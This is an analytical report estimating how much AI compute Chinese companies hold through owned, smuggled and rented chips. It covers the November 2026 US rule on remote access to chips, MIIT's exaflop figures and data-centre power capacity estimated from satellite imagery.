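Tencent has rented B200s in a data centre near Osaka since late 2025, under a contract that Miller puts at $1.2 billion. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had signed a much larger lease with Oracle, for about 100,000 chips in several Southeast Asian data centres over five years. The lease was worth about $7 billion, with 30% payable in advance. Oracle reportedly cancelled it in early November after US officials raised concerns. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under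 Trump's pressure* (2026) reports that officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also asked the company to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not verify the cancellation, and the other reports of it cite the same Financial Times article.

Nobody has named the chips in that lease. If they were H100s, they would have added 100,000 H100e, and if they were B200s, about 250,000, or a fifth of the rented pool. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years is about $1.60 per chip-hour. In August, SemiAnalysis estimated $2.35 for an H100 on a one-year contract. (Infobae gives the gap as 43%, but $1.60 is only 32% below $2.35.) Long leases are cheaper per hour, but a price that low fits H100s or H200s better than Blackwells such as the B200.

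### The 1.12 million H200s

ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to buy chips for their own data centres abroad. The licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released show that they applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, neither approving nor denying them.

ByteDance and Alibaba would have owned these chips, so Epoch AI's ownership data would have included them. The chips would have nearly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

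The applications are evidence of how much more compute the two companies wanted, but probably not a reliable measure. Applying does not commit a company to buy, and a company that expects partial approval has a reason to request more chips than it wants. At $25,000 per chip, the order would have cost $28 billion.

### The November 2026 rule

The rental part of the BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

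*H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s*

The limit is the same for H200s and a little over 300 for B200s. That is less than a thousandth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented compute, so almost any cluster worth using for training exceeds it. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS counts sites together if their networks let them work as one.

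Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes several indirect routes that BIS also closed. The rule covers non-Chinese customers that rent chips to train models for Chinese companies. Suppliers must obtain information about how the data centre checks who owns and controls its customers, and if the data centre won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the Chinese use. The rule also applies to chips already installed. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), companies already renting more than the limit to Chinese customers need a licence within 90 days to continue, so the deadline is 17 February 2027.

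BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. It exempts buyers based in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

BIS also says that much of the renting was never legal. In the introduction to the rule, it says that its 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" in China always covered chips if a Chinese remote user had more than half of their computing capacity. It advises companies that read the ban more narrowly to report themselves. By BIS's reading, parts of the largest Johor sites could have been in breach for years, depending on who rents how much of each site.

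Lawyers have doubts about BIS's authority over rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control this kind of access, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The House passed the bill, but in November it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months. If a court agreed that BIS needed a new law, it could strike down the rental part of the rule.

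### How much the rule will cut off

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as a delay, meaning how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of frontier-usable compute than they would have without the rule. It estimates that the delay by the end of 2028 will be a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of the rented compute that the rule stops, or nearly a year if the rule stops all of it. About half of the spread in its results comes from uncertainty about how much the rule will stop.

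On paper, the rule covers nearly all of the large rented clusters that ChinaTalk can identify. The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems". An operator needs no licence for compute that its Chinese customer uses only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, but the operator must file a report.

The exemption matters because ByteDance, which runs a huge video recommender, is probably the main customer at the two largest Johor sites. Under a strict reading of "exclusively", the exemption would not cover a cluster that chooses videos for TikTok during the day and trains Doubao at night. But someone has to check, and a data-centre operator may not be able to tell the two workloads apart. Chris McGuire said the exemption would be "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS applied it broadly.

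BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide each one individually, but it has not published the factors it will consider. Operators in Southeast Asia expect approvals to be hard to get.

ChinaTalk says the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent compute there, but it expects BIS to close that gap. Moonshot has reportedly been looking for capacity in Europe, where the same limit applies as in Malaysia.

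The national total will depend on what happens to the chips. If American companies take over the leases, as many operators hope, the compute will no longer count as Chinese. Some operators' contracts make this easier because they let the operator cut off Chinese customers if US rules change. But industry officials cited in Mint's article said that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. Chinese companies would then keep the compute, and estimators would have to count it as smuggled instead of rented.

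### Enforcement up to early December

Companies reacted before BIS had publicly ruled on any licence application. Nvidia told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained that "no one knows how to apply for this licence". Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. Damac's Malaysian arm abandoned a $49 million land purchase the day after the rule took effect.

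At the start of November, Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their capacity to customers outside China, which would keep them below BIS's majority-use limit. After the rule came out, some chip sellers went further than it requires and began refusing to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in Haider's *Neoclouds Told To Choose*. If that continues, cloud companies could be unable to get new chips even for rentals below the limit, though chips already running would not be shut down.

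Enforcing US export controls abroad depends heavily on inspections. The US Commerce Department had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. Only one was in Southeast Asia, in Singapore, and the department is adding officers in Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia publishes those disclosures, they could also give estimators their first official data on the Johor sites.

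Nvidia has not opposed the rule in public, although Jensen Huang has long argued that the United States should continue selling chips to Chinese companies to keep them dependent on American technology. Huang left the company in November amid a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive, and returned 11 days later. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia said on 30 November that it was applying the rule worldwide and supported a law to authorise it. It will also require cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips. The tool should help against smuggling, but Nvidia cannot tell from a chip's location who is renting it.

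Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia's responsibility was to "comply fully" with whatever policy the government sets, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). After the hearing, Nvidia asked for "greater certainty" about safeguarding its supply chain.

The government may be the larger obstacle to strict enforcement. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling earlier action against chip diversion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

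## The total for the whole country: adding up supply and checking it against demand

Published totals for the AI compute available to Chinese companies range from about 1.1 million to about 6 million H100e, depending mainly on their dates and on which of the four routes they cover.

Epoch AI has the lowest total, a little more than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million. Its smuggling report provides a check on this figure. The report equates almost 300,000 H100e of allegedly diverted chips with a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies that legal purchases and domestic production came to between 1.1 and 1.2 million.

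The highest, 5.5 to 6 million, is the total implied by the rental share in ChinaTalk's model of November 2026.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site that relayed a South China Morning Post story about the think tank's study. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes its own national figure in exaflops, which comes to about 2.6 million H100e for the end of September.

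| Estimate | Date | Millions of H100e | Range | Smuggled chips | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, owned chips | end of 2025 | 1.1 | – | no | no |
| The same plus Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | end of 2025 | 1.8 | 1.4–2.7 | yes | no |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | April 2026 | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 | yes | yes |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | April 2026 | 2.8 | 1.9–5.6 | yes | yes |
| MIIT, converted from exaflops | end of September 2026 | 2.6 | – | unclear | probably not |
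| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 | – | yes | yes |
| ChinaTalk, implied by its rental share | November 2026 | 5.5–6 | – | yes | yes |

The range in the second row reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling.

### From 1.1 million to 4.5 million

Getting from Epoch AI's figure to the later ones takes two steps: adding what it leaves out, and then adding what has arrived since.

Epoch AI's "China" category covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so it omits the roughly 200,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counted from T-Head, Cambricon and the other Chinese designers. It also omits the 660,000 smuggled H100e and the rented compute, which was probably about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2026.

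For January to October 2026, the calculation below uses ten months of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei and the most that Nvidia's H200 sales could have contributed. It extends IDC's first-half shipment figures for the next four Chinese designers through October and assumes that smuggling continued at its 2025 pace. For growth in rentals, it uses the growth at the tracked sites in Johor and Batam.

| Route, in millions of H100e | End of 2025 | Added by October 2026 | Total |
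|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Huawei | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.43 |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Smuggled | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.06 |
| Rented abroad | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Total | 2.46 | 2.05 | 4.51 |

The result is very close to the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million, and the mix is similar. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports the Institute's shares as nearly a quarter for rentals and a fifth for smuggled chips, compared with 27% and 24% in the table.

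The match doesn't prove much, because the Institute may have used the same inputs. Few people do this work, and they read each other's drafts. For example, Epoch AI's smuggling report thanks Aqib Zakaria, who wrote ChinaTalk's supply count, and the two people who wrote the CNAS paper on smuggling.

The total in the end-of-2025 column is also close to ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk counted fewer smuggled chips (452,000 H100e) but twice as many rentals, and the rentals account for most of the difference between the two totals.

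For 2026, the smuggling row is the least certain. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues for export controls in *China's AI runs on American chips*. It reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require permits for AI chip exports. If all smuggling fell that much, the ten months added 80,000 H100e instead of 400,000, and the total is 4.2 million. But smuggling may have fallen less, because so few H200s were arriving that Chinese buyers had few alternatives.

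### Graphics cards

All of these routes leave out Nvidia's graphics cards for gaming and design. Chinese companies bought more than a million of them in 2026 to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours, and the purchases were legal because the cards fall just under the export limits. In October 2023 BIS set the limit for cards not sold for data centres at 4,800 TPP, about 30% of an H100's TPP. A million cards therefore add at most 300,000 H100e. The cards have no fast links to one another, so they are better suited to running smaller models than to training large ones.

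Cards like these might also explain an odd figure for Nvidia's 2025 sales in China. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites the Chinese news site Guancha, which reported that Nvidia sold 2.2 million of the 4 million AI chips sold there that year. Nvidia's revenue implies sales of about 490,000 H20s, and Epoch AI estimates that another 280,000 chips were smuggled in, which leaves about 1.4 million unexplained. The same source's figure for Huawei, 812,000 chips, is close to what Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis found, so its data isn't obviously unreliable.

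If all 1.4 million cards were legal and just under the limit, they would add up to 430,000 H100e. Together with the 2026 purchases, they would raise the total from 4.5 million to at most 5.2 million. That would close at least half of the gap to ChinaTalk's 5.5 to 6 million, if ChinaTalk counts such cards. The cards could also help explain the 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's survey.

### China's share of the world's compute

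The world total grows so fast that any share of it is out of date within months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it would rise from 20 million H100e in late 2025 to about 26 million by mid-April 2026 and 42 million by mid-October.

ChinaTalk's "about an eighth" compares China's total in April with the world total at the end of 2025. Against the April world total of 26 million, China's share is 11%. The Institute for Progress's 4.6 million is also 11% of the world total for its month, and ChinaTalk's November figure is 12% to 13%. The three estimates that cover all four routes therefore imply nearly the same share, although their totals in H100e differ by a factor of two.

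Epoch AI's customs-based share, about 10% of the compute added since 2022, is close to this even though it leaves out rentals. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces some of the underlying data, reports that China received 18% of the chips by number from 2022 to June 2026 but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip sent to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip sent elsewhere. The newsletter also shows that the US share of new compute was 60–63% a year in 2022–24 and rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

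*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at 15% of the total performance in its dataset and the United States at 75%. Comparing that 15% with today's 10% or 11% gives little evidence of a decline in China's share, because the dataset covers large individual systems and not all the chips sold.

Estimates of the American lead also differ widely. 80,000 Hours gives the United States about 16 times China's AI computing power. ServerNews attributes the same ratio to the Institute for Progress, but describes it as an advantage in compute for training AI. The ratio can't describe all compute, because 16 times China's 4.6 million is 74 million, far more than the 42 million the whole world had in October. If the United States had 72% of that world total, its lead would be about 6.5 to one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares compute installed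 in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms and finds similar ratios of six and seven before any tightening of controls.

### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk published its second estimate a day after the first. Nick Corvino wrote it, starting from the work that Chinese AI systems do and asking how many chips that work needs. Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished. In H100e, the calculation runs as follows:

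*237,000 running models at any moment ÷ 55% average use = 431,000*

*431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000*

*558,000 ÷ 20% of the whole fleet in use ≈ 2.8 million*

The 237,000 is a sum of guesses about each kind of use. The largest, 50,000, is for companies that call AI models from their own software. For this number, Corvino starts from an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, processing those minimums would take 41,000 H100e running around the clock. Corvino then adds the other American suppliers and takes 40% of the result for China. The estimate for recommendation systems is 30,000. The estimate for surveillance, military and industrial uses is 45,000, and Corvino trusts it least.

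The training figure starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino multiplies this by 1.5, arguing that Chinese labs have reasons to under-report, and then budgets 298 million H100e-hours a year for about twenty developers plus video, image and self-driving models. That is roughly 70 runs the size of V3. If training clusters work four months a year at 80% of capacity, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, and the country needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

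The last step does most of the work, since it multiplies everything before it by five. Corvino's range for whole-fleet use is 10% to 30%, based on conversations and figures that others have proposed:

| Share of the whole fleet in use | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

Corvino warns that one percentage point moves the estimate by about 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the range. A point changes the estimate by about 140,000 near 20% and by half a million between 10% and 11%. Changing the 55% matters less, because Corvino's limits of 40% and 70% give 3.6 million and 2.3 million. The match at 2.8 million is weak evidence, even though the two estimates were made separately, because almost any supply count between 2 and 5.5 million would have seemed to confirm the result.

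Corvino's 20% also doesn't match the number it is used to divide. Corvino defines it as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 that Corvino divides by 20% includes inference chips waiting for requests and training clusters that stand unused for eight months of the year. Under that definition, the number to divide is the compute in use, which is 237,000 plus a year-round average of 34,000 for training. Dividing the total of 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published answer.

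The 2.8 million figure is right only if 20% is the share of chips in service at all, and the other 80% are in transit, in storage or waiting for a data centre. Companies that pay grey-market premiums for chips and rent clusters in Malaysia are unlikely to leave that many idle.

Some Chinese capacity is unused, though. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that use of AI computing centres varied widely, particularly at those built by local governments or state-owned investors. UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports a later CAICT finding that data centres in only seven provinces have filled more than 75% of their racks. Empty racks leave room for more chips but don't show that any chips are idle.

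Token counts don't resolve the question either. A spokesperson for China's National Bureau of Statistics said in July 2026 that the country used several hundred trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At Corvino's 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, even 200 trillion a day would take more than 10 million H100e running nonstop, well above anyone's estimate of what China has. Most of those tokens must therefore take much less compute than Corvino's rate implies. That is plausible, since an AI agent resends a long prompt many times and the chips can reuse most of the earlier work.

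Corvino also applies the rate inconsistently. The estimate includes about 1,000 H100e for 300 million casual users at 1,000 tokens a day each, but serving them at 0.8 million tokens an hour per H100e would take about 16,000.

Corvino also used the method to project demand at the end of 2026. China would need about 5 million H100e if use of AI models doubled, and 11 million if it grew fivefold, which is roughly how fast worldwide token use has been growing. The supply estimates for the autumn are close to the lower figure.

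### The official figure in exaflops

MIIT measures China's AI computing capacity, which it calls intelligent computing power. Its vice-minister Zhang Yunming told a press conference on 21 April 2026 that this had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The announcement did not give the numerical precision used for this figure.

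The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) bases its headline on a comparison of the 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that uses 64-bit arithmetic. Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines to the ranking. According to the article, the 1,882 exaflops would be 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard.

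The June figure answers the question. It came out at a Chinese computing conference as 2,185 exaflops "FP16", or 16-bit, and it fits a steady series:

| End of | Exaflops | Millions of H100e at 16 bits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 | China Daily (2026) |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 | UDN |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 | ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座* (2026) |

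If the March figure were in 8-bit operations, it would equal only about 950,000 H100e, fewer than the legal imports and Chinese-made chips that independent estimators had counted by the end of 2025. So the whole series is very likely in 16-bit operations.

MIIT's official count agrees fairly well with outside estimates of the chips inside China, falling between the totals with and without smuggled chips at both dates. At the end of 2025, legal imports and Chinese-made chips came to about 1.3 million H100e, or 2.0 million with smuggled chips, while MIIT counted 1.6 million. By the end of September 2026, the same method gives about 2.2 million without smuggled chips and 3.2 million with them, compared with MIIT's 2.6 million.

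These figures don't establish that the ministry's count includes about half of the smuggled chips. The count may also include graphics cards, old A100s and government-built centres with few users, and it may miss clusters whose owners don't report them. It also measures rated capacity, not the computing power that centres deliver. CAICT's Wang Yue told Chinese media that this can differ a lot between centres with the same hardware, depending on how well they handle communication between chips and recover from failures.

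MIIT's figures from before mid-2025 aren't comparable with the later ones in the series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites MIIT for 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024. The June 2026 figure was 177% above the June 2025 figure, which puts June 2025 at about 790 exaflops. In the six months between, Chinese companies did not acquire the 700,000 H100e needed for that increase, since they were buying H20s, each equal to 0.15 H100e, and Huawei's annual output was under 600,000. MIIT must have changed what it counts or the precision it uses.

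A rival series from IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecasts 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9%. That implies about 1,370 for 2025, compared with MIIT's 1,590. Both series forecast about 10,000 exaflops in 2030, or 10 million H100e if the precision is 16 bits. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* attributes the government-side forecast to Liu Wenqiang, vice-president of a state research centre for the information industry. That forecast implies growth of less than 40% a year, after 146% in the year to September 2026. Interfax also reports that 52 Chinese sites have more than 10,000 AI chips each. Together they have at least 520,000 chips, a minority of a stock that grew by about 4 million in 2025 alone.

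### The forecast for 2027

The Institute for Progress expected the total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, about 65% of it from US-designed chips. Rentals would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million by the end of that year, accounting for more than two fifths of the total increase.

The forecast dates from October, before BIS restricted rentals. It would fall to 7 million if the November rule froze rentals at their current level, and to 6 million if the rule ended them. Rhodium Group estimates that the American lead would double to 12 to one in 2027 if the US strictly enforced its rules against rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. Even 8.8 million would be only about 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 if the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

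The Institute's 65% and TrendForce's forecast that Chinese designers will make nearly 90% of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware, can both be true. TrendForce's figure covers one year's open sales, while the Institute's covers everything accumulated over several years, including smuggled chips and chips in Malaysia. In the route-by-route table above, Chinese designers supplied 88% of the compute that China obtained in 2026 through legal imports and its own production, but only 39% of the October total.

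### Who is counting

Several of these estimates come from people who want tighter controls. The Institute for Progress argued against allowing H200 sales, and it published its October study with a call for stricter limits on cloud access, smuggling and legal exports. ChinaTalk's April article recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and its November article welcomes the BIS rule. Epoch AI presents its data as a resource for researchers and policymakers and makes no such recommendations in the reports cited here. Rhodium modelled both looser and tighter controls, but it thinks either would first require closing off smuggling and unregulated rentals. MIIT has an interest in reporting a large number.

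It isn't clear which way a supporter of controls would be tempted to lean, because a high figure for smuggled and rented chips suggests that the rules have gaps, while a low figure for Chinese production suggests that they work. The Institute doesn't appear to have exaggerated the gaps in its October numbers, where smuggled and rented chips make up about 44% of the total, against 50% in the table built mostly from Epoch AI's figures. But its earlier forecast of Chinese production was too low, an error that suited its case.

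## Data-centre power: who occupies China's capacity

The most complete public evidence for dividing the national totals among Chinese companies is the power capacity of their data centres. A company can't run more chips than its data centres can power, and analysts can estimate that power from buildings, leases and satellite images. They usually report IT power, which is the electricity a data centre can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads.

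### Mapping a thousand buildings

Until recently, published estimates of even China's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of fifteen, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis report (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Capacity is hard to estimate because ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is private, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the documents are in Chinese.

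SemiAnalysis counted capacity building by building. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators, works out when each facility enters service, and identifies tenants where it can. For the leading operators, it also divides capacity based on what is known about their customers. It found just over 24 GW of delivered capacity, about 20 GW more with a delivery date, and a further 30 GW that companies have announced.

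The United States will have 56 GW by the end of 2026. Adding SemiAnalysis's figures for the other regions gives about 111 GW worldwide. China therefore has a little over a fifth of the world's data-centre power but only about 11% of its AI compute.

A count of buildings also includes landlords that financial analysts tend to miss. GDS and VNET, the two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the United States, have won barely a third of the orders ByteDance and Alibaba have placed since 2024. State-owned telecoms carriers still own a third of China's data-centre capacity.

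UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* gives SemiAnalysis's figures for the five largest technology companies. They are forecasts for the end of 2026, and the shares below divide them by 24 GW:

| Company | Capacity in China, end of 2026 | Share of 24 GW | Leased or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5.3 GW | 22% | nearly all leased |
| Alibaba | 3.9 GW | 16% | more leased than built |
| Tencent | 2.4 GW | 10% | about equal |
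| Baidu | 1.1 GW | 5% | more leased than built |
| Huawei | 1.0 GW | 4% | nearly all built |
| Total | 13.7 GW | 57% | |

These figures leave out the capacity that the companies lease abroad.

ByteDance's figure is the largest and probably the hardest to check. A company that builds its own data centre usually announces it, and local officials often do too, but a tenant may appear only as an unnamed customer in its landlord's accounts. For example, Epoch AI listed VNET, the landlord of one large campus in Inner Mongolia, as the owner of the chips there until 30 October 2026, then changed the entry to ByteDance and marked it speculative.

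ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* relays Chinese press reports from September that ByteDance was negotiating for another 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which would double its capacity in China. Nobody has confirmed the talks.

### Alibaba's 20 gigawatts

Alibaba is the only one of the five with a public long-term target this large. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference on 22 September 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's data centres worldwide would exceed 20 GW by 2032, according to ITHome's *阿里吴泳铭：全力投入 AI 基础设施建设，目标到 2032 年阿里云全球数据中心规模超 20GW* (2026). Reaching 20 GW from 3.9 GW would require growth of about 31% a year, but the true rate is somewhat lower because the 3.9 GW covers only China.

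On 19 November, about two months after Alibaba set its 20 GW target, Wu told investors that the company might lower both the target and its capital spending, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支* (2026). The American rule on rented compute took effect the same day. Wu expected compute in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and production of domestic chips to expand after that. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba thought the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad and was still assessing how much.

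The 20 GW is therefore weak evidence of how much compute Alibaba will have. A company can sign leases and put up buildings years before it has chips for them, and it can drop plans for buildings it has not started.

### Reading one site from above

Epoch AI estimates which chips individual data centres contain. Its estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the most detailed for any Chinese site.

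The first step is to measure the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat shows how much power the building can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

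The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It now thinks that four in five of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

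Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the model gives 286 MW for four densely cooled buildings at Horinger, three of which are running. Epoch AI compared this estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Both have to power the cooling as well as the servers, so their capacities suggest that 286 MW is slightly too high.

The images also show when each building started. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a coloured smear, and a still one does not. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these smears, along with water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside, to date the site's growth:

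| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service about three months after Huawei sells them. It then divides the power by what each chip draws, including the chip's share of the server and network. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, which is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

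Estimates of a site's compute can depend more on which chips it is assumed to hold than on anything in the images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 the institute cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100e to 53,000, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 MW to 197 MW. Epoch AI had stopped assuming that the site held only 910Cs and instead assumed a mix that includes about 84,000 Nvidia H20s.

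### From megawatts to H100e

Horinger's 81,000 H100e on 170 MW comes to about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW, or about 1,240 per megawatt, for the Texas campus where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. The Texas campus gets about 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt. Including servers and networking, each of its Blackwell chips draws only about a third more electricity than one of Horinger's Ascends but provides more than three times the compute.

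This comparison is easy to get wrong because data centres have two kinds of power figure. Abilene's facility power, which includes cooling, is 147 MW for each of its eight buildings, and dividing by that would give only about 860 H100e per megawatt. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that Epoch AI's database reported facility power at launch. Older figures for American sites therefore don't match the current ones for Horinger.

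SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* also counts "critical IT power", and the firm says it built the Chinese version to the same standard. But SemiAnalysis counts delivered capacity whether or not the racks are full, while the 170 MW at Horinger appears to cover only the occupied ones. (Multiplying the 286 MW for all four buildings by 76% gives 217 MW, almost exactly Epoch AI's projection for December.) Horinger provides about 360 H100e per megawatt of the total capacity Huawei has built there.

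ByteDance's 5.3 GW would hold 1.9 million H100e at 360 per megawatt, or 2.5 million at 480. The total stock inside China at the end of 2025 was about 1.3 million, or 2.0 million including smuggled chips. The five companies' combined capacity would hold 4.9 to 6.6 million, compared with about 3.3 million in China in October 2026.

Horinger's rate is not typical of every site. The differences come mostly from the chips that Epoch AI assumes, as its pages on *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei* show when set beside the others:

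| Site | Chips assumed | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | B200, B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab (perhaps ByteDance) | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | not given | 118 MW | 48,000 | 410 |
| Huawei Wuhu | H20 and several Ascends | 197 MW | 53,000 | 270 |
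| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

The five Chinese sites average 385 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, the 3.3 million H100e inside China would need about 8.6 GW, or roughly a third of the country's capacity. The total could be lower, because smuggled Blackwells use much less power for the same compute.

A second comparison also suggests that AI chips fill only part of China's data-centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling. China's 24 GW of IT power would be about 31 GW on that basis, enough to run all of those chips.

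### What else uses the power

Ordinary servers must account for a large part of the rest. ByteDance stores and streams video for Douyin, and Alibaba and Tencent run shops, payments, games and office software, as well as clouds for other companies' websites. Even a data centre built for AI uses some of its power this way. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* allocates 48 MW to ordinary processors and storage in its worked example of a 400 MW site.

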